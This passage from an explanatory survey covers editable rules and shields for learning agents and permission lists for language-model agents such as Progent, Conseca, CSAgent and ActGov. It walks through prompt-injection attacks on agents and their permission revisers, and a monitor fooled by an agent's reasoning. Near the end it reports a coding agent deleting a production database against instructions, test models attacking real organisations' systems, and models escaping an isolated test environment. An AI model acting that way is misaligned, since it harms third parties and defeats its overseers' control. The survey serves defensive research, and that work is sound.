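Pranger and Könighofer (2026) call this a pre-shield in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces only unsafe choices, for example with braking. Its designers must therefore supply a rule for picking the replacement, whereas a pre-shield lets the policy pick the alternative itself.

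The mask stops forbidden actions but doesn't help the agent find another way to its target. To help with this, LiveSpec gives the policy the active rules as part of its input and trains it under randomly chosen sets of rules. If the agent still visits the same state three times, a standard search algorithm called A* takes over for the rest of the run. A* uses the same mask to discard forbidden moves.

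### Closing one aisle

Suppose a robot has to go from A1 to A5 in this small warehouse. It has reached A2 when a supervisor closes A3 for maintenance.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | Robot | Closed | | Goal |
| B | | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf | |
| C | | | | | |

The edit has the following effects:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Version 3: stay off the shelves | Version 4: stay off the shelves, do not enter A3 |
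| Permitted at A2 | East, west, wait | West, wait |
| Shortest route from A2 | 3 steps, along row A | 9 steps, back to A1 and along row C |
| Audit record | Version 3 active | Version 4 active; added "do not enter A3"; blocked "east" at A2 |

If the policy gives east a probability of 0.90, west 0.06 and waiting 0.04, the mask changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. But once the robot is back at A1, the mask lets it go east again because A2 is still open. A policy that ignores the new rule could go back and forth between A1 and A2 until A* takes over and finds the route along row C.

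LiveSpec logs changes to the rule set, the actions it blocked, and whether the policy or the search chose each step. The symposium paper also calls for a record of where each edit came from, so an auditor could trace the detour to a particular decision.

If the supervisor had closed A3 one step later, the robot would already have been inside. It could then have left without breaking a rule against entering A3, but a rule against being in A3 would have put it in violation before it could react. The same problem arises when a planner raises a minimum distance too suddenly.

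### An edit that leaves no route

If the supervisor also closes C3, the rule set is still feasible because the robot always has a permitted action. But no sequence of permitted actions reaches A5, so the robot never delivers, even though it obeys every rule. The mask can't reveal this problem because it checks one action at a time.

After the edit, the robot can reach only A1, A2, B1, C1 and C2, so A* can check all five cells and report that the goal is out of reach. A system could run this search before applying the edit and prompt the supervisor to confirm it.

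This check may take too long in larger problems. Khandelwal and colleagues note that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, while the policy needs only one quick calculation per step. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million 10-step sequences and a trillion 20-step sequences. A search that skips states it has already reached avoids most of this work in a small grid, but not when the state includes the positions of many movable boxes.

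The supervisor also needs to know which rules are in conflict. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a planning tool that lists minimal sets of conflicting requirements. Removing any one requirement from a set resolves that conflict. In the warehouse, the set is "A3 is closed", "C3 is closed" and "deliver to A5". The supervisor can reopen either cell or cancel the delivery. When there are many conflicts, Eifler and Hoffmann suggest showing those that involve the latest change.

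### What the demonstration covered

Khandelwal and colleagues tested LiveSpec in three simulated domains, each with three prepared rule sets. The agent makes a delivery in Warehouse, rearranges stacked blocks in Blocks World, and pushes boxes to marked positions in Sokoban.

| Domain | No added rules | Rules that force a detour | Rules meant to block the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 36 steps | 38 steps | Unsolved after 200 steps |
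| Blocks World | 3 steps | 4 steps | Unsolved after 18 steps |
| Sokoban | 8 steps | 15 steps | Unsolved after 32 steps |

The learned policy solved problems under the first two rule sets by itself in Blocks World and Sokoban. In Warehouse, it stalled after 8 to 10 steps, even with no added rules, and A* produced the remaining 28 steps. The Warehouse results therefore mainly show a search algorithm restricted by the mask.

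In 75 trials, applying an edit and taking the next step took 0.55 milliseconds on average. In the live demonstration of a detour, the presenter ran the agent without the rule, reset it, added the rule and ran it again. This shows that the agent can follow a new rule without retraining, but not that it can recover from an edit halfway through a task.

The paper is unclear about whether the blocked tasks were impossible. It calls the six solved rule sets "feasible", which implies that the other three were not, but it also describes those three as unsolved within the allotted budgets. It then reports that A* alone solved both constrained Warehouse rule sets. If one of these was the blocked set, a route existed and LiveSpec missed it. An operator needs to know whether a task is impossible or the agent ran out of time, because only an impossible task requires changing the rules or the target.

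The guarantee covers only hard constraints, and it depends on the code that translates each rule into a mask. A rule about fragile items has no effect if the robot can't recognize them. The symposium paper calls such mismatches a central risk. Each new domain also needs its own translation code. The tests used small domains with six training rule sets each. Khandelwal and colleagues say lasting changes to the environment may still require retraining, and they have not yet worked out how the system should detect when it needs retraining.

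Preferences are harder to edit because they only shape the reward, which a trained policy normally doesn't use when choosing actions. A new preference therefore has no effect unless the policy receives it as input, the system reweights the permitted actions, or the policy is trained further. The symposium paper proposes limited further training for large changes in preferences and for new constraints that leave the policy with few familiar options.

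### Shields that look further ahead

LiveSpec's mask can allow a step that breaks no rule but leads into danger. The shield of Pranger and Könighofer instead calculates the risk of each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V is the lowest probability of a later accident that any policy could achieve from there. Suppose a step east takes a robot onto ice, where it has a 10% chance of sliding into a pit whatever it does next. A one-step rule against entering the pit allows the step. A shield with a risk threshold of 5% forbids it.

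This shield needs a model of the environment with all its probabilities, which takes expertise to write. The program calculates the risks once, before training, and stores them, so a person could change the threshold from 5% to 1% immediately, without recalculating them. Adding a second pit would require new calculations. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky actions, so the threshold isn't a hard bound in those states.

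Some systems edit their own rules. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a program that detects when an assumption about the environment has failed, repairs the rules and computes a new shield. According to the paper, the safety and progress guarantees hold through these repairs, and the program reports which assumptions or guarantees it weakened. But if the program weakens a safety rule, the agent is held only to the weaker version, so a person should probably approve such a repair before it takes effect.

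### What human approval adds

Approval lets someone responsible for the consequences decide whether, for example, closing an aisle is worth a late delivery. An approval requirement can be a hard constraint. In one of the symposium paper's examples, the shield blocks a tool until a supervisor approves its use.

The LiveSpec paper describes no second approval for edits and no rules that an operator can't remove. Adding a rule can stop useful work, but removing one can allow an accident, so removals need more scrutiny. An organization could let any operator close an aisle and require a second person to reopen it.

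*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Naibei and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes a different division of authority. Its example is a robot that helps a person with impaired health and movement. The robot suggests activities, and the person can refuse or stop them at any time. The robot may warn that leaving now will mean a pile of things in the living room, but "ultimately the human decides". A planner chooses readable tasks, model predictive control handles the movements, and both levels learn.

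In this design, the person decides what the robot does but doesn't edit its collision limits. LiveSpec's operator edits the limits directly and gets no warning about the consequences. With a warning like the care robot's, a warehouse supervisor could learn that closing A3 will add six steps, or that closing C3 as well will stop the delivery.

However, the care robot's mathematical formulation lets learning adjust the predictive controller's constraints, costs and model of the robot. Only the limits on control inputs, such as motor commands, stay fixed. If the collision limits are among the adjustable constraints, the learner could change a limit that the person believes is permanent. People would need to approve such changes or set outer limits on them.

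### Whether people foresee the effects of a rule

There is little direct evidence on how well people approve rule changes, and none of the following studies tested this with an agent that was already running. The closest experiments asked people to judge fixed rule sets. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann showed 62 people a simulated game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them.

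Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. The 13 people familiar with formal logic did somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred rules in plain English to formulas, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

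Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in another paper titled *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before approving a rule set, or one losing route before rejecting it. They scored 66% without feedback on their routes and 67% with it, compared with 62% for people who drew none. These differences in score were not statistically significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. The overall score of 65% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test had two possible answers instead of three.

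Three winning routes don't show that every permitted route is safe. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could automatically show people edge cases, such as routes that only just satisfy the rules. This seems more useful than asking an approver to imagine them. The rule sets in these experiments were much more complicated than "do not enter A3", so people may judge simple edits more accurately.

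Home automation has the same problem. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* starts from the observation that people who change if-this-then-that rules must work out how the new behavior differs from the old. A preview of an edit could show that difference directly, as the two warehouse routes do.

Explanations of conflicts seem to help people make trade-offs. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues asked people to choose goals for a family's afternoon, a delivery service and a Mars rover. Each task had 100 participants, half of whom could ask why a plan left out a goal and learn what they would have to give up to include it. These participants found better plans on average in all three tasks, but the advantage was not statistically significant for the rover. The comparison may favor explanations, because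 Eifler and colleagues excluded people who could ask questions but never did, and the control group had no equivalent test of engagement.

Explaining through a chatbot made little difference to the results. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, gave 131 people a harder version of the family task, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. People who could ask a language model questions in their own words scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, compared with 20.5 for people who chose from fixed questions. About one in seven in each group found the best plan. The chatbot's users rated the explanations as more helpful, so an approver's satisfaction with an explanation may be a poor predictor of how well they then decide. The researchers also switched off the feature that turns a user's own words into new goals, so the study didn't test whether people can safely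 write new rules that way.

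## Software agents whose permissions change with the task

An office assistant built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as one that sends an email or pays a bill. Each call specifies a tool and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message, so ordinary code can check the call against a list of permitted calls before it runs. LiveSpec's action mask checked a simulated robot's moves in the same way, using rules that an operator wrote. An office assistant's tasks vary too much for anyone to write a new list by hand for each one.

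In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a second language model drafts the list of the agent's permissions from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code enforces the list. The second model is the planner, the agent is the controller, and the list is the bound.

The list has to be narrow because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. If the agent is allowed to email anyone, the planted instructions can make it send out the contents of the user's inbox. Blocking all outgoing email prevents this attack but also stops the agent from answering mail.

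### An email task with two revisions

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as

allow "send Slack message" when recipient = alice,

where Slack is a workplace messaging service. The code checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

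In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email titled "TODOs for the week" requires.

| What the agent has just done | Permitted calls | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Received the request | Search for that email | First list |
| Found the email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack | Also read the 20 latest emails, look up the user's Slack account and send Slack messages to anyone | Widening, which needs approval |
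| Looked up the account, "alice" | The same, but Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| Read the emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | The same | None |

The planted instruction leads the agent to try to email the inbox to the stranger. The code blocks the call because no rule allows sending email, and the agent then posts the summary.

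### Why only widening needs approval

Write A(P) for the set of calls that a list P permits. A revised list P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it permits nothing the old list blocked. Any other revision is a widening. To tell them apart, Progent uses a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a call that P′ permits and P blocks. If there is no such call, the revision takes effect at once. Otherwise it waits for approval.

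A revision widens a list if it permits anything the old list blocked, regardless of the list's length. Suppose a list permits payments of up to $100 to a landlord. Lowering the limit to $80 narrows the list, but replacing the rule with one that permits $10 to somebody else widens it, because the old list blocked that payment. If one revision lowers the landlord's limit and adds the new recipient, the whole revision waits, and the $100 limit stays in force in the meantime.

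Progent's users can review each expansion of an agent's permissions themselves, automatically accept or refuse all expansions, or set different rules for different tools.

An organization can also write fixed rules that no revision can override. These rules must explicitly forbid any call the organization wants to rule out, because the task's list can still permit anything they don't forbid.

### What automatic revision added

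Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the model that writes the list. Without a defense, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. The first list alone, which the model writes before it sees any outside text, reduced the success rate to 2.5%. Automatic revision reduced it to 1.0%, even though the researchers accepted every change that widened the permissions, to simulate a careless user.

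The first list therefore accounts for about 96% of the improvement. Revision probably helped because narrowing the list removed permissions that the first one had granted. Shi and colleagues report that revision also let the agent complete more tasks than a fixed list did.

Refusing every widening of the list made successful attacks slightly rarer still, and having a person review the first list and every widening reduced them to zero. But the researchers assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address, whereas real users may not recognize one.

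Only 6% of revisions widened the list of allowed tools, so a task with ten revisions would need approval 0.6 times on average. Stricter settings would probably require approval more often. An unchanged list counts as a narrowing, and fixed rules in these tests already allowed the tools that only read non-sensitive data, so the list never had to widen to include them.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The AgentDojo figures leave out attacks that need no extra permission. For example, a list that permits hotel bookings can't prevent text from steering the agent toward a different hotel.

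Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *ActGov*, where they ran Progent with four other models. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 6 to 35 percentage points on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and by 43 to 55 points on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow instructions they find along the way. Zhang and colleagues say their version used "predefined privileges", so they may have run it without automatic revision. That would hurt most on AgentDyn, where the list often has to widen.

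### When planted text misleads the reviser

The model that revises the list reads some of the same untrusted text as the agent, so planted instructions can mislead it too. Progent limits this exposure by first having the model decide whether a tool call could require a revision, without showing it the call's result. The model reads the result only if the answer is yes.

Suppose planted text then gets the model to propose a revision that permits emailing the stranger. The solver classifies the revision as a widening, whatever reason the model gives for it. The revision therefore needs approval, but the approver might still grant it.

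Shi and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at the reviser, including planted instructions to permit the tools the attacker needed. The attacks succeeded only slightly more often than before. But the researchers accepted every widening of permissions in this test, so the approval step could not stop any attack. The result mainly reflects how well the model resisted these particular attacks.

Automatic narrowing also has a weakness. In the email example, the second list permits Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker falsified the account lookup, the reviser could restrict messages to the attacker's account. The code would apply this change at once, because the old list already permitted those messages, and the agent would send the summary to the attacker. A more cautious user could refuse to permit messages to "anyone" and wait until the agent has looked up the account. Permitting messages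 to "alice" would then widen the list, so the user would have to give a second approval but would see the name before the agent could send anything.

Planted text could also get the reviser to remove a tool that the task needs. The agent would then stay within its bound but miss its target, and restoring the tool would require approval.

### Approving a list before the agent starts

Another way to protect the model that writes the list is to keep untrusted text away from it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes one list per task and doesn't revise it. The model sees only the user's request and information that the developers trust, such as email addresses and folder names. It gives a reason in plain English for each rule, and developers can have the user approve the list before the agent starts.

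Readable reasons make this check easier, but a reason can differ from the rule it describes. In the paper's example of a list for answering urgent work email, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on the user's list of work contacts. The rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including those of colleagues who aren't among those contacts and an outside address such as eve@work.com.example.net. A user who read only the reason would approve the rule believing it to be stricter than it is. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, perhaps automated ones, to catch such mismatches.

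One test compared Conseca with fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed 14 on average with no restrictions, 12.2 when it could do anything except delete, and 12 with Conseca. It completed none under a policy that banned every change. In a separate test, an email contained a request to forward all messages about urgent security problems. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when its task was to carry out requests in urgent emails.

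These tests didn't measure how well people check the lists. In the experiments with capture-the-flag rules, people often misjudged what a rule set allowed, although those rules were more complicated than a typical Conseca list.

A fixed list also suits some tasks badly. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to write the list without knowing what the manager requested, so it must either permit many actions or risk blocking the task.

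### Preparing the rules during development

People who see many approval prompts start to approve them without thinking. This is one reason Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, move this work from users to developers. They also found that the rules a language model writes on the spot are inconsistent. When a model wrote rules for the same function several times, their average similarity was only 0.76 out of 1, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

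In the CSAgent system, developers prepare rules in advance for each function of an application and each purpose a user might have. A language model drafts the rules, and developers can review and correct them. For example, if the purpose is to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the purpose is to remove a particular file, the agent may delete only a file the user named. At run time, another language model matches the user's request to the prepared purposes, and code checks the agent's actions against the rules.

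On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.2% to 2.0%. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, down from 53.8% to 35.5%. The drop was largest in the messaging tasks, from 64.8% to 18.1%. Gong and colleagues explain that many tasks depend on information from the web or email, which the team had marked as untrusted.

They also built an agent that writes its rules at run time, similar to Progent and Conseca. It did slightly worse than CSAgent on both measures, with 4.8% of attacks succeeding and 33.2% of tasks completed. It also added 104% to the running time on AgentDojo, compared with 48% for CSAgent. On two other benchmarks, CSAgent added less than 5%.

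Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks. They calculated this figure from the geometric mean of the attacks' success rates on three benchmarks, which gives extra weight to the lowest rate. With an ordinary mean, the share blocked is 98.9%. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers made the "attacks" by pairing actions with requests that didn't match them.

The tests ended a task as soon as an action failed a check. In real use, CSAgent can ask the user to decide, or it can give the agent a hint and let it continue, so more tasks might succeed. For the same reason, the tests don't measure how many prompts users would still see.

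Because every user has the same rules, developers can fix a mistake once for everyone. But users whose purposes nobody anticipated will have more actions blocked and see more prompts.

### Checking proposed rules against fixed requirements

ActGov, the system of Zhang and colleagues, also prepares its rules before deployment, but a solver has to confirm that they meet fixed safety requirements. A requirement might be that the agent never sends data to a recipient whose address came from untrusted text. A language model proposes rules, and the solver searches for a situation in which they would permit a violation. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. If it proves that the rules permit no violation of any requirement, administrators review and deploy them, and they stay fixed while the agent works.

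ActGov describes every situation with a limited set of labels to make the proof possible. The labels include whether the task needs this tool and where the recipient's address came from. Code can determine some labels, but a language model has to supply others, including the source of an address. The proof covers every combination of labels, but not labeling mistakes. If the model labeled 2% of untrusted addresses as coming from the user, the rules could permit calls to all of the mislabeled addresses, even though the solver had found no problem with the rules.

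The table shows the results with one model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, as the agent. The share of tasks completed is for runs without an attack.

| Defense | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, rules developed on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
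| ActGov, rules developed on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

ActGov's advantage over Progent on AgentDyn depends on using rules drawn from AgentDyn itself. Those rules came from half of the benchmark's attack cases, and judging by the scores, the test without attacks appears to have used all 60 of the benchmark's tasks. The model that proposed the rules had therefore probably been given many of the same tasks. With rules from the other benchmark, ActGov stopped every attack but also blocked most of the legitimate work.

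Even in familiar settings, agents completed far fewer tasks with ActGov's protection. When AgentDyn's attacks were running, ActGov reduced the rate of successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but task completion also fell from 72.9% to 51.1%. In 100 runs, that is about 8 fewer successful attacks and 22 fewer completed tasks. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that handles payments, but probably not for one that drafts meeting notes.

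For the main results, GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, with human review. Zhang and colleagues also tried five rounds without review, using three other models. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with any of the resulting rule sets, but the agent completed only 28% to 53% of tasks. The solver can reject rules that permit too much, but the requirements it checks don't stop a model from proposing rules that block actions the agent needs for its task.

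### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

In all four systems, code makes the final decision on each call. Many agents instead get their limits as sentences in a prompt, which *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. With read-only access, the agent's attempt would have failed.

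An instruction in a prompt is a soft bound, because the model may ignore it by mistake or follow a planted instruction instead. It can still be useful, since an agent told its limits wastes fewer attempts on blocked calls. Baracaldo recommends enforcing a limit in code whenever it is precise enough. Some limits are too vague for that. For example, no program can test exactly whether an answer is too flattering, so a model has to judge it.

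Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that the code that enforces an agent's permissions should run outside the agent, where the agent can't bypass it, and that every connection should stay blocked until a policy allows it. They would add a model to judge the context of some calls, because a list of approved recipients can stop an agent from contacting a stranger but not from telling a restaurant-booking service about the user's medical history.

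Code can also enforce a badly chosen limit. Baracaldo notes that Conseca enforces its policy deterministically but that a language model writes the policy. The distillation column had a similar weakness, since its controller accurately tracked the drifted targets that a language model had proposed.

### When the enforcement was missing

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into fictional targets. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

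The designers had relied on the network to enforce the bound, and when that failed, the prompts contained no instruction against using the internet. The prompts said "you have no internet access", which describes a limit but doesn't forbid anything. It also gives a model a reason to treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet".

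Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The September assessment put more blame on the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

To test this, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model kept attacking as the signs that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Another had correctly concluded that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, this model attacked much less often. Clear instructions about which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented some of the harm,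 but they would still have been a soft bound.

Anthropic also checked whether its existing safety filters would have stopped the models. One filter, which uses a model to judge each action before it happens, would have denied 66% of the actions in one incident but only 7% in another, possibly because the second looked so much like an ordinary exercise. A separate monitor, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of actions in the most serious incident when it had access to the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Progent's code and solver don't have this weakness, because they examine only the calls and the lists, not the agent's explanations.

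Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the permitted targets in the prompt, and run a monitor that can end a test. It also wants them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

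Such checks can miss flaws that nobody knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Code enforced the environment's limit, but the limit relied on that code having no exploitable flaw.
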